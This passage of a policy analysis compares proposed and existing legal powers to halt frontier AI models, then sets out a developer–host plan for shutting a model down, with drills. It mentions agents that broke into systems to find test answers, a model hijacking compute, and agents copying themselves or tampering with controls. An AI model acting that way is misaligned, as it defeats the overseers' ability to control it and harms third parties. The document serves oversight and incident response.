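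AWS could meet this test for Claude on Bedrock even though it didn't train Claude, because it runs the model and sells access to it. CoreWeave and SpaceX would not meet it for models that their tenants run, because renting out machines is neither operating a model nor selling access to one. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach the revenue threshold. The bill doesn't specify how to count revenue when a model is only one part of a product.

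Of the two main bills, only this one would expressly require companies to prepare. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill would not expressly require them to test that ability, though CISA would have to verify compliance after an order, by inspection if necessary. The binding rules would be due within 90 days of enactment and CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down within 180 days, so companies might have to comply before seeing the guidance.

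It is also unclear which copies of a model a company would have to be able to stop. The duty applies to the technology "of such covered entity". If that included every copy of Claude, Anthropic would need a way to stop the model on Bedrock, where it cannot enter the accounts, and inside the Pentagon, where military officials regarded a supplier's off switch as a threat. CISA could avoid this by limiting the duty to the copies each company operates. That would fit the current arrangements much better, but an order to Anthropic alone would then leave Claude running on Bedrock.

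A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The bill does not limit how long an order lasts.

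Defying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, roughly 11 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that strongly disagreed with the government could afford to pay that for some time. The attorney general could also ask a court to force it to comply.

The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected chair of their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before its term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again.

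### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would give the commerce secretary the power to order a shutdown. An order could suspend or restrict a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release to customers. The section is part of a much broader bill on overseeing frontier developers, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

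The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The definition largely follows California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law that was not written for deciding when to switch a model off.

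Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill would let the government act before anyone was hurt, but only against a very large danger. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it did no harm, while officials could issue an emergency order only if there was the prospect of a catastrophe. To issue one in July, the secretary would have had to show that agents hunting for test answers might cause a billion dollars of damage. That is arguable, since the agents broke into another company's systems, but it would have been difficult to show quickly.

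Orders would come in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for ending it.

The bill goes furthest in its list of who must obey. An order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer. It binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. Federal courts use similar wording for injunctions. In 2015 a New York federal court held, in *Arista Records v. Tkach*, that an injunction against a music piracy site also bound Cloudflare, which had kept providing services to the site after learning of it. A host that knew of an emergency order and kept running the model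 would be in a comparable position.

Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison would probably give a chief executive a stronger reason to comply than the fine. An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model by default, including those that a host's customers had made.

But the bill doesn't expressly require anyone to be able to carry out an order. Large developers would have to publish how they respond to serious incidents, but the section on emergency orders neither requires anyone to build a shutdown mechanism nor provides for inspection afterwards.

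The table applies both bills to the five hosting arrangements. The entries follow from the texts as introduced, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Arrangement | Who could receive an order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Whom an order would bind under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-run on rented servers | Developer | Developer; probably the host, once it knows of the order |
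| Managed model service | Host, if it earns enough from the model; developer for its own service | Developer; host, once it knows |
| Developer-run service sold through a cloud | Developer; arguably the cloud company | Developer; cloud company, once it knows |
| Isolated government deployment | A contractor that runs and sells the service, if it earns enough | Developer and knowing participants, but risks from lawful federal activity don't count |
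| Open weights | Companies that sell access and earn enough | Developer and knowing participants; probably not a stranger who downloaded the file |

### Where the American measures overlap

The two House bills might conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such an action only by expressly referring to the relevant section of the FRONTIER Act, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't do. A developer would therefore have an obvious ground to sue over an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, though the Department of Homeland Security could answer that it was responding to a past incident and not to an imminent risk. Adding a sentence to the AI Kill Switch Act that refers to that section would prevent the conflict.

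The same clause looks like a response to what happened in June, because it would make an export-control letter unenforceable if the real reason for the letter was catastrophic risk. But the clause might have less effect than it seems to, since the government could still rely on export law by describing its concern as foreign access to sensitive technology.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. It would require AI companies to build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). Rand Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. One senator's objection is enough to defeat such a request, so there was no vote, though the headline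 of The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) suggests one. Both men are Republicans, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported the day before Kennedy's request that senators expected none of the chamber's AI bills to advance.

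Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. It is probably Kennedy's bill, because his is the Senate kill-switch bill in the news coverage. They list a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean separately from Lieu's. Kean's bill could be a House version of Kennedy's or a third approach, so a company preparing for either should compare the texts before treating them as the same bill.

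The same list includes an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced on 18 September as a step towards creating a kill switch. A governor's executive order normally directs state agencies, so this one probably doesn't by itself require a developer or host to stop anything. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so a later California law requiring one might survive. A revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November would in any case let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one.

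Newsom had already vetoed a state shutdown bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to fully shut down a covered model before they began training it. Companies that operate large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model.

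SB 1047 would have required CoreWeave to be able to shut down the servers it rents to OpenAI. The bill did not specify when an operator should do this, or override a contract that prohibited the shutdown. None of the later bills described here requires a company that only rents out machines to have this ability.

### Powers outside the United States

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

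This procedure suits a dispute about compliance better than an emergency. The Commission can evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any action. It has no equivalent power under Article 93 over a company that only hosts the model. When a finished AI system presents a risk, national authorities can act against a wider group, including distributors and deployers, and may give them up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure, but that duty covers products in listed uses, such as hiring, not the general-purpose model underneath.

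The UK government declined in September 2026 to take a specific power to shut down AI systems. Ministers could still make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 in a serious enough emergency. But they would have to write the order and work out which company to send it to while the emergency was happening.

China's rules give officials more direct control over services. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which could mean network companies blocking access. Officials can therefore act through companies other than the developer, but blocking would protect only users in China and leave the model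 running elsewhere.

| Measure | Who may order a halt | On what finding | Which company must obey | Duty to build or test a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control (in force) | Commerce Department | No published standard for AI models | The recipient; possibly others who knowingly help | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Large companies that operate and sell the model | Build; no express duty to test |
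| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, and others who know of the order and participate | None express |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No emergency power for officials | – | – | Build: developers and large cluster operators |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Provider of the model | High-risk systems only |

### A willing host with no order

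Suppose agents running on rented chips are breaking into hospital networks. The host's engineers can see the attack traffic and want to switch the machines off, but the developer insists it is a false alarm and refuses to act. The host's contract with the developer resembles CoreWeave's with OpenAI, so the host can't suspend the service on its own judgement.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government might not hear about the attack in time. The developer would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The host would have no duty to report one, so its confidentiality clause could make a voluntary report risky.

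If the secretary did learn of the attack and ordered a halt, the order would go to the developer. The bill would give the secretary no power over the host, because it only rents out machines. The host's contract allows suspension under a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over the host, and the secretary's order to the developer would be neither. The government would have to hold a hearing before fining the developer, or ask a court for an injunction. An injunction could also bind the host, but the agents would have been in the hospitals' systems while the government sought it.

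The result would be different on a managed service. A company like AWS would probably be covered in its own right, so the secretary could order it to stop the model without involving the developer. AWS's standard terms would probably have let it act sooner anyway, so the bill helps most with the hosts that are already best able to act without it.

The FRONTIER Act would do more for the host that rents out machines. Once the secretary had served a provisional order on the developer, an official could send the host a copy, and the host would then risk $10 million a day if it knowingly helped run the model. It could reasonably treat this as a legal requirement to stop. The developer might reply that supplying electricity and chips isn't participation. *Arista Records* suggests that this argument would fail, but it was one trial court's decision about a different kind of service, and a cautious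 host might want a judge's ruling before it acts. Section 8 doesn't protect a host from a lawsuit if it stops the machines and the order turns out not to have bound it.

Existing law may offer a quicker route. Commerce could try sending an export-control letter to the host itself. Like Anthropic, the host couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it would have to stop the service for everybody. But this approach depends on the disputed theory that access to a model is an export. A court order under ordinary computer-crime law is a better prospect. In 2011 American prosecutors obtained orders to seize servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and to send those computers a command to stop. A similar order addressed to the host would satisfy the contract.

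None of this helps until an official decides to act. Congress could fix much of the problem by letting either secretary name in an order any company that runs the model or supplies its computers, and by protecting companies that obey from breach-of-contract claims. It could also give hosts a lawful way to report what they see. Either bill could include these changes without altering the threshold for an order.

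### Whether governments should have this power

Developers and hosts can have financial or contractual reasons to leave a dangerous model running. A public official doesn't lose sales by ordering a halt, and can bind companies that have no contract with one another. In June, days before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

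Officials can make mistakes, and they usually know less about a model than its developer does. Anthropic's later tests of weaker models gave some support to its view that the government had overrated the danger from Fable. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings, and a technical assessment wherever the department has published methods for one, but a provisional order can go ahead without that assessment. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill provides for the office that would advise the secretary, license auditors and review incident reports. The secretary can ignore the office's advice in any case. Risking a short mistaken halt may be acceptable in order to stop a real attack, provided somebody competent reviews the halt within hours or days.

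Political abuse worries critics more. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. When the June order came, the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Even if the order had a sound technical basis, people had reason to suspect another motive. A government could also punish a company by threatening a halt without formally ordering one. In a similar case, Amazon dropped WikiLeaks after a call from Senate staff.

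Supporters of a new law can point to what happened in June without one. The government already had a power it could use overnight, with no published standard and very little court review. The FRONTIER Act would add time limits, reports to Congress within three days and published final orders, but court review would still be slow. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could suspend a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and the secretary would choose who held the first hearing. A withdrawal as long as Fable's, which lasted less than three weeks, could begin and end before a judge reviewed it. Letting a court review a provisional order within a few days, while the order stayed in force, would reduce this risk with little loss of safety.

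Foreign users have the least protection. The June order was aimed at them, and a foreign hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it because of a decision its own government had no part in. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, which could also provide for moving customers to an earlier version. A halted company would have to warn users where practicable. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict access for particular groups of people or through particular channels, which could spare foreign hospitals or cut off only foreigners. Neither bill would give a foreign government a right to be consulted. A foreign customer that can't tolerate such a halt needs a replacement model from another country, or one it can run itself.

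A shutdown law would also create a new target for criminals. Marlin, a critic of the AI Kill Switch Act quoted in Computer Weekly, warned that they would try to steal the shutdown buttons at the major AI companies, forge orders to use them, or demand a ransom for them. Companies already have controls that can stop their models, so the law would not create all of this danger, but staff who expect government orders may be easier to fool with a forged one. Marlin also argued that the bill "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign models beyond the reach of any US order. That is correct and limits what a shutdown power can achieve, but it is a weaker reason to reject the power for the largest models, which need so much hardware that a few companies run most of them.

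Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The two House bills name an official and a threshold, but they are much less clear about what has to be turned off when several companies run the same model. If an official sent an order only to the developer, the model might keep running on another company's servers.

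## Writing and rehearsing a joint halt plan

A developer and a host can write and practise a joint plan for who turns a model off, without waiting for a law to settle the question. Several published protocols offer a starting point, but most give the host little to do because they were written for cases where the developer controls the servers.

### What the published protocols ask of the host

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early incident plan for released models. The plan covers measures from blocking one user to destroying a model, and applies only where the developer "or another upstream party" controls access. In one of its scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 am to get more computing power. The developer's security team works out what is happening by 5 am, and its leader orders an emergency shutdown while the chief executive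 is asleep, as the team's playbook allows. The company that owns the computers only gets an alert. On Amazon Bedrock, the same team would have had to ask AWS to shut the model down.

An appendix gives hosts a larger role. It proposes a shared playbook in which developers, hosts and regulators record, for each kind of incident, what information each party has, which controls it can use, what it is responsible for, when it must inform the others and how it makes decisions. This is a good outline for a joint plan, though the paper leaves the companies to fill in the details.

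Most later protocols focus on the developer again. In 2025 Somani and colleagues recommended that developers set escalation protocols, hold regular exercises and prepare "rapid and flexible" containment, but these recommendations included no separate task for hosts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, from May 2026, sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers responses up to closing a single facility, and the paper's example is an event that developers are "trivially able to arrest" without outside help. But a developer that rents its machines can't close a facility without help. Most halts that one developer and one host could arrange would fall into Class 0, so their plan needs finer levels within it.

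The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) puts the affected developer's teams in charge of the response. It lists outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies as possible helpers, but not the company running the servers. This omission is odd, given that the forum's members include Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Since March 2025, members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which could help them prepare but does not commit any of them to stop a model.

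The most recent US guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by the standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies wrote its ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, presented them as advice on rogue agents in general. The agencies add only that the practices may also suit deployers, so the intended audience does not include a company that just rents out machines.

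The agencies also define a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. This would exclude an attack by a thief using stolen access keys. A host that sees attack traffic going to a hospital can't tell whether a person or the model started it, so a joint plan should cover both cases.

Two other works do include hosts. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that cloud providers, like developers, could keep a separate AI risk team and a formal route for escalating concerns. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of this year's agent incidents, blames them partly on poor coordination among the responsible organisations. It recommends a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and agreed terms for independent access to that record. These arrangements are similar to those its author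 proposed for large cyber-attacks on states.

*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in Congress on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents. For now, developers and hosts will have to work out the details of a halt plan themselves.

### Contacts and authenticated requests

The first page of the plan should list a duty officer at each company for every hour of the week, with a deputy and a phone number that doesn't depend on either company's systems. The host's duty officer must be able to give the stop command or reach someone who can within five minutes, so an account manager who can only promise to pass on the message doesn't qualify.

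The host must verify that a halt request is genuine, because a forged one could cut off thousands of customers from a model that is working properly. The developer can sign each request with a key stored on a hardware device, and the host can confirm the request by calling the developer on the number in the plan. The request should give the exact model version, the regions, the severity level and the deadline. Both companies should keep their signing keys away from any system that an agent can reach.

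A request to restart a model should need stronger proof than a request to pause one, because a forged restart could put a dangerous model back into use. If the signature on a pause request fails but the caller seems genuine, the host could pause one suspicious workload while it checks. At worst, this would briefly interrupt service for one customer.

### Severity levels and pre-authorised actions

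Pre-authorisation means both companies approve an action before an incident, so the duty officer only has to check whether the conditions are met. A simple scale might have three levels. The suggested deadlines run from when the host receives a valid request or sees the evidence itself.

| Level | Evidence | What the host may do without further approval | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: suspicious workload | One account or group of machines is doing something its owner can't explain | Pause that workload | 15 minutes |
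| 2: faulty version | The developer asks, or the same behaviour appears in unrelated accounts | Block that version on every route the host runs | 60 minutes, including tests |
| 3: active attack | Agents are damaging outside systems, copying themselves or tampering with controls | Stop the servers and cut their network links | 15 minutes |

On rented servers, the host may be unable to tell model versions apart, so the developer would do the blocking at level 2. The host would stop any machines that the developer identified but could no longer control.

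Level 1 resembles a practice that O'Brien and colleagues describe at Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to pause the production line. Amazon similarly lets its customer-service staff remove a faulty product from sale. A host's engineer who sees a rented machine attacking a hospital should have at least as much authority.

The developer would have half an hour to show that the alert was false, the same limit OpenAI has set for its own staff. If nobody replied, the pause would continue. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends a similar default for automatic shutdown systems, which should disconnect the AI if they are compromised. This default is sensible for a suspicious workload, but a hospital's diagnostic tool needs a backup before the default is applied to it.

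### Evidence, notices and restart

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) is an early-stage proposal to spend the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. This order suits a strange event that has already ended, but during an attack, stopping the agents comes first. If the host continuously copies its logs to separate storage, it can turn a server off without losing much evidence.

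The plan should divide record-keeping. The host keeps the account details, network connections and commands sent to the machines, while whichever company holds the prompts and tool instructions keeps those. Both should use the same clock and case number, and suspend automatic deletion from level 1 upwards. The companies should also agree in advance which outside investigators may see the records and for how long, to avoid a dispute like the one that followed OpenAI's July incident.

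The first message between the companies should go out even if no one knows the cause yet. It needs to include only the model version, the time, the behaviour and the action requested. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines can lead to unreliable reports if they are set as though the cause were already known.

The plan should set its own deadlines for notifying authorities. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. Those deadlines are too long to help with a halt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct phone line between hosts and law enforcement. The plan should say which company makes each call, or each may assume the other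 has called.

O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first and helping them switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. On a managed service, the developer may not know who these customers are, so the host should keep a list of them and record which backup each one has tested.

Clinical trials offer a useful example of how to restart an AI model after a halt. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a vaccine trial pauses if either the company or its independent safety board finds a participant's illness worrying. The board then investigates and makes a recommendation, which regulators review. This can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 trials. Two companies could use a lighter version in which either may pause the model, but both must approve restarting it.

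Before the model returns to service, someone has to remove whatever caused the incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that lifting containment too early recreates the original problem, and suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. For a cloud model, that could mean running for a day on a few servers with full logging and no internet access for its agents. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise list verifying and strengthening containment as a step before agents resume work.

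### Clauses for the contract

A plan that conflicts with the contract may fail when the host's lawyers read both. CoreWeave's published agreement with OpenAI, for example, would not allow the level 1 pause on the host's own judgement. The companies could add clauses like these, which a lawyer would need to put into proper form:

- The host may pause a workload if it reasonably believes that the workload is attacking someone else's systems. It must tell the developer at once.
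- The host will carry out a genuine stop request at any hour, within the deadline for its level, and confirm what it has stopped.
- Each company will tell the other within an hour if it learns of dangerous behaviour by a model on the host's machines. This doesn't breach confidentiality or count as an admission of fault.
- Neither company owes the other damages for a halt made in good faith under the plan, even if the alert was false.
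- The developer keeps paying for the paused machines for up to three days. During that time the host may not use them or rent them to anyone else.
- Time lost to a halt doesn't count against any promise about availability.
- The model returns only after both companies have approved it in writing. If they still disagree after three days, an independent reviewer decides.
- These clauses override every other document in the contract, including order forms.

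O'Brien and colleagues recommend the exception for availability because penalties for downtime could push a developer to bring back a dangerous model. They also recommend that developers require backup arrangements in their contracts with deployers.

A developer might object that these clauses could let a host that competes with it, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, shut off its product. Banning the host from using the paused machines removes one motive for abuse, but the host could still gain if the developer's customers left during a halt. The good-faith condition would let the developer sue over a halt ordered for that reason, though it might struggle to prove the host's motive.

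Hosts may worry that a right to act will make courts expect them to watch every customer. The contract can state that the host has no general duty to monitor, but that clause can't bind anyone who didn't sign it, such as a hospital. Lawyers should also check competition law before rival companies agree to withdraw a product together. The Frontier Model Forum had to account for competition law when it designed its information-sharing arrangements.

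### How much time pre-authorisation saves

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model at 3 am and needs a host to withdraw the model from a managed service. The figures below are illustrative, but two match real ones. The 30 minutes for verification matches OpenAI's limit, and the 40 minutes for execution matches the time Google took to apply its emergency switch in June 2025.

| Stage | No plan | Contacts agreed | Contacts agreed and action pre-authorised |
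|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Verification | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Contact | 45 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Approval | 90 min | 90 min | 5 min |
| Execution | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| Confirmation | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 240 min | 200 min | 115 min |

Agreeing on contacts in advance saves 40 minutes. Pre-authorising the halt saves another 85 minutes, because the host's managers and lawyers have already weighed the contract and the lost revenue. If the harm were growing by $20 million an hour, saving those 85 minutes would prevent about $28 million of harm.

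115 minutes is still a long time to let an attack on a hospital continue. The companies could block the model first and verify the alert while it is off, which would cut the total to 85 minutes but cause more false halts. Execution would then take nearly half of the 85 minutes, so the host would gain more from building a faster switch than from shortening the paperwork further.

### Letting either company halt the model, or requiring both

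Suppose the developer fails to halt the model in 5 per cent of real emergencies and the host fails in 10 per cent, and their failures are independent. If either company can halt the model alone, it keeps running only when both fail, which happens in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent of emergencies. If both must act, the halt fails when either company fails, which happens in 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 per cent of emergencies.

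Letting either company halt the model also raises the rate of wrongful halts to nearly the sum of their separate rates. Suppose the developer wrongly halts the model after 2 per cent of harmless alerts and the host after 3 per cent, again independently, and that there are 200 harmless alerts a year. All of these rates are illustrative.

| Rule | Real emergencies in which the halt fails | Harmless alerts that cause a halt | Wrongful halts a year |
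|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | 5% | 2% | 4 |
| Host decides alone | 10% | 3% | 6 |
| Either may halt | 0.5% | 4.9% | About 10 |
| Both must act | 14.5% | 0.06% | About 1 every 8 years |

Briefly pausing a single workload ten times a year might be acceptable, but withdrawing a model that hospitals use that often probably would not be. A plan could therefore let either company act alone at levels 1 and 3, where the harm is narrow or already under way. At level 2, a host that suspects a version is faulty could first give the developer half an hour to show that it isn't.

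The 0.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two companies fail independently. Shared software can break that assumption, as several large outages have shown, and so can shared information. If the host relies on the developer's monitor for alerts, both companies will miss whatever the monitor misses. If the monitor missed 4 per cent of emergencies, both would fail at least eight times as often as the table suggests.

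Another weakness of a managed service such as Bedrock is that AWS has to carry out the halt, whichever company decides on it. If AWS's stop command failed in 3 per cent of emergencies, halts would fail at least that often even if Anthropic had an equal right to order them. On rented servers, each company can have its own way to stop the model, but the host can stop only the part that runs on its own machines.

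### Drills

By their own accounts, companies have some practice at halting models, mostly their own. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested rolling back a model worldwide within 12 hours. It also reported that it had run a full live drill in the past year and had a named incident commander and a 24-hour, seven-day duty roster. OpenAI reported that it could rapidly roll back models "globally" and had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. A joint drill would show whether "globally" includes the GPT models that Microsoft and AWS run.

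*AI Security Priorities* calls current incident response "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and recommends discussion and operational exercises, with model theft, adversarial inputs and compromised training as example scenarios. Developers and hosts should add a scenario in which a model misbehaves on the host's machines and the developer is slow to respond. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power shutdown when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify, and this is also a realistic case to practise.

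Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on AI companies' plans for the aftermath of a major incident. Those plans cover a later stage than the first hour, when engineers have to find the right machines and turn them off.

| Drill | How often | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the duty officer at a random hour | Weekly | Minutes until someone who can act answers | No such person within 10 minutes |
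| Send stop requests, some of them forged | Monthly | Minutes to accept or reject each one | The host accepts a forgery, or takes over 5 minutes to accept a genuine request |
| Withdraw a harmless test model from every platform | Quarterly | Time of the last answer on each route | Any answer after 60 minutes |
| Halt a test workload without the usual console, email or lead engineer | Twice a year | Time to stop by the backup route | The backup needs one of the missing systems or people |
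| Run a full incident, from first alert to restart | Yearly | Time for each stage, completeness of logs, customers successfully moved to backups | Missing evidence, a critical customer without a backup, or a restart that only one company approved |

A test model has no real customers, so withdrawing it won't reveal forgotten fallbacks or prompt angry phone calls. Planned retirements can test for both with little extra work. A developer retiring an old version has to remove it from every platform anyway, so the companies could use the emergency procedure and time it. Customers would already have had months to prepare.

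Some drills should be false alarms, to test whether staff can restore a healthy model without skipping the checks. Others should begin with the host noticing the problem, so that it practises making requests as well as obeying them.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a real halt will work. A host that fails one halt in ten still has a 66 per cent chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row. The companies would need 29 independent drills to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Weekly calls reach that number in about seven months, which is a good reason to test the cheap parts of the plan often. The full exercise is too expensive to run weekly, so the companies should study each delay in it even when the halt succeeds.

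A drill should also count as failed if the halt worked only because an engineer happened to know someone at the other company, since that person may be unavailable next time. Each failed drill needs a named person to fix the problem and a repeat within a month. If a host fails repeatedly, the developer can keep its most dangerous models off that host's machines until the host passes.
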